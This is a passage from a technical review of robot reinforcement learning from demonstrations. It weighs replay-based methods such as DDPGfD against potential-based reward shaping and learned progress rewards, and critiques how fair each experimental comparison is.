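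The main comparison, DDPGfD with the sparse reward against DDPG with the shaped reward, fails the first and third conditions for fairness. Only DDPGfD had the 100 demonstrations, and the two agents trained on different rewards. The learners were nearly the same, since DDPG also had prioritised replay, n-step returns and the weight penalty. Vecerik and colleagues fixed the learners' settings in advance. The shaped reward was neither based on a potential nor derived from the demonstrations. The comparison shows that 15 minutes of demonstrations can replace a carefully tuned reward, but not that replay uses demonstrations better than a shaping potential would.

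Comparing two DDPGfD agents that both had demonstrations gives a cleaner result. The agent with the sparse reward learned nearly as well as the one with the shaped reward. At least for these tasks, a shaped reward added little once demonstrations were in the replay buffer.

A single demonstration was enough for DDPGfD to solve the clip task with the sparse reward. Vecerik and colleagues tried 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 100 demonstrations and found diminishing returns at 50 to 100. They were surprised that one was enough, because each demonstration contains only one transition with a reward. But that one rewarded transition is also why a single demonstration was enough in the corridor.

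The experiments also included training a real arm to insert the clip. In two runs, DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned faster than DDPG with the shaped reward. The robot had the socket's position and calculated its reward from its joint positions, so the test did not involve judging success from images.

### CRSfD: a potential for a changed task

Vecerik and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on the task the agent had to learn. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward*, studied what happens when the task changes afterwards, for example when the hole for a peg has a different shape or is in a slightly different place. An agent that copies the demonstrations then misses the hole. Its failures accumulate in the buffer and lower the values along the recorded path, so the agent eventually avoids the whole path,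 even though most of it still leads in the right direction.

Their method, CRSfD (conservative reward shaping from demonstration), keeps the demonstrations in the replay buffer and also uses a potential to shape the reward. The learner, which they call SACfD, combines soft actor-critic with DDPGfD's way of replaying demonstrations. For the potential, they train a network to predict the discounted return from each demonstrated state. In the corridor, this would give the earlier values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

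Guo and colleagues also train the potential network to output 0 for states drawn at random from the whole space, because a network can output any value for a state it has not seen. Suppose the corridor again has a side room off state 2 that no demonstration entered. CRSfD gives this room a potential of 0, so the agent loses 0.9 by going in. This keeps exploration close to the recorded path, which makes sense if the new goal is nearby. If the goal has moved far away, the agent has to accept losses before finding it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less as the tasks become more different.

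The second change is a higher discount factor. They calculate the demonstrations' returns with one discount factor, γ₀, and then train the agent with a larger one, γₖ, which also goes into the shaping reward:

F = γₖΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ₀ = 0.9, going right in the corridor had a shaped reward of 0. If γₖ is 0.95, going right from states 0, 1 and 2 has shaped rewards of 0.041, 0.045 and 0.05, and waiting still has a negative one. The agent therefore gets a small reward for following the demonstrator at each of these steps, even before its first success. The shaping reward uses the learner's discount factor, so policy invariance still holds for the task with γₖ.

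Guo and colleagues prove that this gain persists under small changes to the task. If the new task's transition probabilities differ from the old ones by less than a certain amount, the expert's actions still have a positive immediate reward on average. Suppose that going right from state 2 now sometimes leaves the agent in state 2. With the two discount factors above, the theorem guarantees a positive average reward only if this happens less than about 2.8% of the time. A direct calculation shows that the average reward stays positive up to about 53%, so the method can tolerate much larger changes than the theorem covers.

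The 40 demonstrations, each 50 steps long, came from a policy trained on a hole shaped like the digit 0. The agent then had to learn insertion into holes shaped like the digits 1 to 4, with a reward of 1 for full insertion and 0 otherwise. Over five training runs of up to 300,000 steps, CRSfD did best on all four shapes. Replay alone did not guide the agent effectively. GAIL and POfD, which reward resemblance to the demonstrator, failed most of the time.

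A second experiment changed the position of the hole as well. At the start of each episode, the simulator moved the hole by a random amount within a square 4, 6 or 8 mm wide, and the robot could not see where the hole was. On the original shape with the smallest shift, CRSfD and replay alone performed similarly. As the shift grew or the shape changed, replay alone fell further behind. These comparisons used three training runs each.

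This experiment comes much closer to a fair test, because both agents had the same demonstrations, the same success reward and essentially the same learner. However, CRSfD raised the discount factor in addition to adding a potential. When Guo and colleagues left out either refinement on the hole shaped like a 3, the agent learned more slowly. Part of the gain therefore depended on the higher discount factor, which affects both the shaping reward and how far ahead the agent plans.

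The experiment also measures only what a potential adds to replay, so it doesn't show whether a potential could replace it. The closest comparison is with another of Guo and colleagues' baselines, RS-GM, which is Wu and colleagues' method of building a potential from a generative model. Guo and colleagues call SACfD the best baseline, so RS-GM ranks below replay alone. They discuss the results for every baseline except RS-GM, so the size of the gap is unclear. Wu and colleagues' potential also depends on the recorded actions, so it should suffer more than most potentials when the right actions change.

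Finally, they transferred the trained policies to a real arm with 1 mm of clearance around the peg. The arm succeeded in 92% to 100% of 25 attempts per shape, but they did not run the other methods on it.

### A bonus for staying near the demonstrations

*Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) also combines replay with an extra reward, but the reward is not potential-based. The agent sees only camera images. When its current image is close enough to one from a demonstration, it gets a bonus of αᵏ, where α is below 1 and k is the number of steps left in the demonstration after that image, so the bonus is larger near the goal.

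The difficult part is deciding which images are close. Two images of a maze may differ by only a few pixels even when the agent is on opposite sides of a wall. Zhao and colleagues train a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which another model can predict the effect of an action, then measure distances between these lists. In one maze, the true distance from one position to a nearby one was a quarter of the distance to a farther one. Comparing pixels gave a ratio of 0.98, which hardly distinguishes the two distances. A compression trained without predicting the effects of actions gave 11.8, which reverses their order. Zhao and colleagues' measure gave 0.48, which is too high but preserves the order.

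To keep the agent from waiting near the goal to collect the bonus, Zhao and colleagues penalize every step before success by at least the size of the bonus. If the penalty is 1 and α is 0.9, waiting in state 3 of the corridor gives a net reward of −0.1 per step, so the agent never gains by waiting. The bonus can still make the agent prefer a detour. Suppose the corridor had a shortcut that reached the goal in two steps but passed through a state far from the demonstration. With γ = 0.9, the agent would prefer the recorded four-step route if the success reward were below about 2.8. Zhao and colleagues used a success reward of 100 in their robot experiments, which makes this unlikely.

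The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 5 to 20 scripted demonstrations each. The easiest was lifting a block, and the hardest was moving a can, which took even the demonstrator about 90 steps. Over five runs per task, the method learned faster than three other algorithms given the same demonstrations. Those algorithms also used different learners from the method's, so the comparison does not show how much the bonus contributed.

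In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues started with an ordinary image-based learner whose buffer contained the demonstrations, then added one component at a time. The first addition guaranteed demonstrations a minimum share of each batch. The second limited the critic's values to the range that the rewards allow. (The paper gives the lower limit as (1 − γ) times the step penalty, but it should be the penalty divided by 1 − γ.) Together, these sped up block stacking and made it possible to move the can at all. The last addition, the bonus, slowed learning at the very beginning but made the agent reliable much earlier on the can task.

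With the same demonstrations, learner and success reward, the extra reward made the most difference on the longest task. An agent that replays a 90-step recording still has to find its way back whenever it strays, which the recording doesn't show. Rewarding the agent for coming close to any demonstrated state gives it a target.

On a real robot arm, the full method learned three tasks from 5 to 10 demonstrations, which took 2 to 6 minutes to record. It achieved 100% success at reaching a coloured patch after 26 minutes, at reaching a block after 1 hour 40 minutes, and at opening a drawer after 2 hours 32 minutes. Training the image model took about half of that time. Zhao and colleagues did not train a robot without the bonus for comparison.

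### Progress rewards in 2026

More recent experiments often start from a robot policy that already works some of the time. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves such a policy using a single successful recording. Its model learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles to judge whether two five-frame clips show the same stage of a movement. While the policy trains, the model compares the robot's latest clip with every clip of the recording and uses the best match's position in the recording to measure the robot's progress.

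The model leaves its progress estimate unchanged if the match with the recording is much weaker than the recording's matches with itself. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its progress exceeds its previous maximum for that attempt, so it cannot collect this reward by waiting or moving back and forth. But the reward can favour a slow route. In the corridor, walking to the goal would return 4.17, including the success reward, while a shortcut that jumped there in one step would return only 2, because it reaches a new maximum once instead of four times.

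Yang and colleagues tested the reward on four tasks with a real two-armed robot. They used DSRL, a method that leaves the existing policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded after 30, 60 and 90 training episodes.

| Task | Before training | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 16, 19, 23 | 17, 18, 20 | 19, 23, 29 |
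| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 9, 15, 20 | 13, 17, 20 | 17, 21, 25 |
| Pass an object between hands | 2 | 5, 12, 14 | 3, 4, 5 | 14, 22, 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 2, 3, 7 | 4, 9, 9 | 4, 12, 25 |

Across the four tasks, the RARM agents succeeded 54 times out of 120 after 30 episodes, slightly more often than the sparse-reward agents after 60. The advantage was largest on the shirt task, in which the robot had to fold the shirt, turn it and fold it again. A complete fold almost never happened by chance, so the sparse reward gave the agent very little to learn from. On the object-passing task, Robometer did worse than the sparse reward at all three stages of training. A dense reward can therefore reduce sample efficiency if its estimates are poor.

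This comparison keeps the learner and the starting policy fixed, but only the RARM agents had a demonstration. They needed just one, which Yang and colleagues took from the starting policy's own successes, so recording it required no extra human effort. The RARM reward also replaced DSRL's usual penalty of 1 per step, so the rewards differed in more than the added guidance. Because each figure describes one trained policy, the table does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment also does not show whether replay would have closed the gap, because none of the agents replayed a human demonstration.

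In simulation, RARM had the best overall results on nine tasks, with five runs each. Every baseline combined a different dense reward with the success signal, so these runs cannot show how much RARM improves on the sparse reward alone.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a progress model on about 27,000 episodes. Many were failures they produced in simulation by making the robot miss its grasp, drop the object or hit something, and they lowered the progress label after each failure. On a test set, the model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.230 for the best existing model. When trained without failures, the model had an average error of 0.131.

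For reinforcement learning on LIBERO, they added the model's score to the success reward after every five actions. They scaled the scores to total at most 1, the value of success, over an episode. Without discounting, an agent that can finish reliably then gains nothing by hovering near the goal. They describe the results as competitive with or better than those from the sparse reward. This gain is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues found, and the starting policy had already practised these tasks through supervised training on LIBERO demonstrations.

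On a real robot, Fang and colleagues also used DSRL, but kept its step penalty and added the progress score. With the score, success rose from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket. These gains would be impressive after only about 20 and 10 episodes of training, respectively, but each percentage comes from 10 attempts. Over both tasks, the agents succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with the score and 10 of 20 without it. If the two rewards worked equally well, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five.

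### The same best policy at different speeds

Neither RARM nor DenseReward guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping does, but learning can still be slow, because the guarantee concerns total returns and the agent has to act long before it has accurate estimates of them.

Müller and Kudenko show this by adding the same constant to the potential of every non-final state, which works like a change in the starting values. At first, every entry in the table has the same starting value, Q₀. The first update raises an action's value only if

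shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀

and a good potential should satisfy this for steps forward and violate it for all others. With starting values of −1, the corridor's agent kept waiting in state 0, because the shaped reward of −0.073 is above the threshold of −0.1. Adding 1 to the potential lowers the shaped reward of every step that does not end the episode by 0.1. The first wait now lowers the value of waiting from −1 to −1.073, while going right keeps its value of −1. The agent moves on after one mistake.

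Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, using starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, they tried several constants, with five runs per combination. Only the agents with the matching constant learned the best route within 250,000 steps. The others did not improve in that time, although their potential ranked the states perfectly and the best policy was the same for all agents.

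With a penalty of 1 per step instead of a success reward, even the matching constant was unreliable. For a starting value of 0 and γ = 0.95, the calculation lowers the potential by 20. Ending an episode in any way, including by running out of time, then adds about 20 to the reward. Some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. Deep Q-networks were also sensitive to the constant. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, only two of the tested constants led to a reliable solution, and the better one exactly cancelled the task's penalty per step.

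The shape of the potential also matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava. Each barrier had one opening, and its position changed every episode. The agents used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both came from a map the agent could not see. The experiments did not use demonstrations, but the results apply to any potential of the same form.

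In the lava task, agents trained with the shortest-path potential learned faster than those trained with the sparse reward alone or the straight-line potential, with both sizes of view. The area under their learning curve was larger by 0.27 to 0.39, with p-values between 0.007 and 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests. Agents trained with the straight-line potential did not clearly differ from those trained with the sparse reward alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran ten agents per condition, 160 in all, and fixed the learner, the measures and the statistical tests in advance. This makes their experiment the most carefully controlled one here, although it compares potentials and does not compare shaping with replay.

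The straight-line potential also more than doubled the number of early deaths in the lava. Both potentials are minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and are 0 wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Dying is still never the best policy, because the shaping rewards cancel over the episode, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. A potential based on a demonstration's return would instead discourage dying, because it is positive before the episode ends and drops to 0 when the agent dies.

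These negative potentials also reward the agent for doing nothing, as the corridor potential (minus the number of steps left) did. With γ = 0.99, each step spent at the starting distance earns 0.01. Over a full episode of 324 steps this comes to 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in an episode that succeeds after 20 steps. Discounting removes the advantage in theory, but PPO rescales the rewards and learns from their sums over short stretches. In the wall task with the smaller view, some agents with the shortest-path potential became stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential so that standing still was penalized, but some agents still got stuck, so the reward for doing nothing cannot be the whole explanation.

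Their other test shows that policy invariance is still valuable. They rewarded some agents for every reduction in distance but did not penalize them for moving away again. An agent could then collect about 2 in reward by stepping back and forth between two cells, while the task itself gave at most 1. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task.

### Conditions that favour each approach

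None of these experiments compares two agents that differ only in whether they replay the same demonstrations or just build a potential from them. Brys and colleagues compared their potential with HAT, and D-Shape's demonstrations had no actions to replay. Judging which approach is faster therefore requires combining results from different experiments.

Replay has the advantage when the demonstrations come from the task itself, use the same kind of actions as the agent, and are fairly short. In DDPGfD's insertion tasks, adding a carefully tuned reward to replay helped little. CRSfD's shaping potential also made little difference when the hole stayed close to its original shape and position.

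A potential becomes more useful when the recorded actions no longer work but the recorded states still lead in the right direction, as with Guo and colleagues' changed holes. Unlike replay, a potential can also use video recordings. In both cases, the potential has to reflect the obstacles between the agent and the goal, and the engineer may have to adjust it to the learner's starting values.

On long tasks, replay alone may be too slow because the agent often strays from the recorded path and rarely succeeds. Zhao and colleagues' can task and the shirt-folding experiment suggest that dense guidance helps most on these tasks, though neither used a potential-based reward. It makes sense to start long tasks with replay alone and add a potential if learning stalls. The engineer can build the potential from the same recordings and compare the results with the earlier runs to see whether it helps.
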